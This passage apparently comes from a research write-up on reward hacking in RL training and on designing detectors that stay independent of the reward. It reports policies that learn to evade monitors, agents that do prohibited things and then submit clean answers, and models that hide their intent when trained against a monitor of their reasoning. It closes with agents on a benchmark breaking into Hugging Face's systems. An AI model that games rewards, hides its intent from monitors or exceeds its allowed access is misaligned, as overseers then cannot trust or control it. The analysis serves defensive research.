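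This makes the accuracy figures less certain. If the judge overrates confident, exhaustive answers and the monitor has a similar bias, the monitor will pass the responses the judge overrates, and a test that uses a third model with the same bias will show high accuracy. Weakening perfect labels by 10% or 30% cannot simulate this shared bias, which makes the judge and the monitor err on the same responses. Human labels help, but people disagree about style too, and they would have to label responses from late in training, when the hack has taken its final form.

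### A detector that stays out of the reward

Once a detector's output affects the reward, training favours whatever lowers its alarm rate, including both honest answers and hacks that the detector misses. A falling alarm rate could therefore mean that the policy hacks less or that more of its hacks go undetected. Running the detector again cannot show which, because it would miss the same hacks. The same problem arises when a rubric judge checks for prohibited behaviour during training and afterwards counts how often it occurs, as in the Dynalize experiments.

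A second detector that never affects the reward can help show whether the policy has stopped the behaviour or only learned to evade the first detector. Suppose both detectors flag 20% of responses early in training. If the one used in the reward later flags 2% and the other still flags 18%, the policy has probably learned to produce the behaviour in forms that the first detector misses. If both fall to 2%, the behaviour may have become rare, or both detectors may be missing the same instances.

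The follow-up found a large blind spot shared across judges. Three runs used Qwen3-235B as the monitor, and its accuracy fell by 43%. On the same policies, the accuracy of three judges that had played no part in those runs fell by 34% (DeepSeek V4 Flash), 33% (Kimi K2.5) and 30% (GLM 5.1). Keeping a judge out of training therefore avoided only a modest part of the drop, at least when that judge was another language model with the same instructions. The team suggests that stronger judges or better instructions might have reduced the drop.

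A second detector is likely to be more independent if it works differently from the first. For a suspected stock phrase, it could be a simple count of how often the phrase appears. For an unknown hack, it could be RHDA run on the whole log, or a few people who compare early and late answers without seeing the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel was independent in one respect, because its verdicts were never used in the reward. It revealed more when it worked without the rubric.

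Developers also have to limit how they use such a detector. They can use it to decide whether to stop or investigate a run. But if they keep adjusting the reward until the detector stops raising alarms, they are selecting policies that it does not flag, even though they never train on its verdicts. This selection is much weaker than in training, because it involves a handful of decisions instead of thousands of updates. A developer who needs a final check could reserve another detector, or a set of human ratings, for a single use at the end.

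### Actions outside the graded answer

All these penalties and criteria apply to the text that the monitor or judge receives. In the coding task, that text contained the whole hack. But an agent that searches, edits files or runs programs can do something prohibited and then submit a clean answer. A veto on the final answer would not cover the earlier step, however accurate the judge. DR Tulu's judge, for instance, never received the pages that an answer drew on. A monitor needs the record of the agent's actions to catch such behaviour, and the developer also has to restrict what the agent can access.

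An agent's written reasoning may reveal such a plan, but Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that training against a monitor of that reasoning can teach a model to hide its intent. This is a strong reason to use the reasoning as an independent check and leave it out of the reward.

In July 2026, agents running on an internal OpenAI model were working on a cybersecurity benchmark when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* mentions reward hacking as one suggested explanation.
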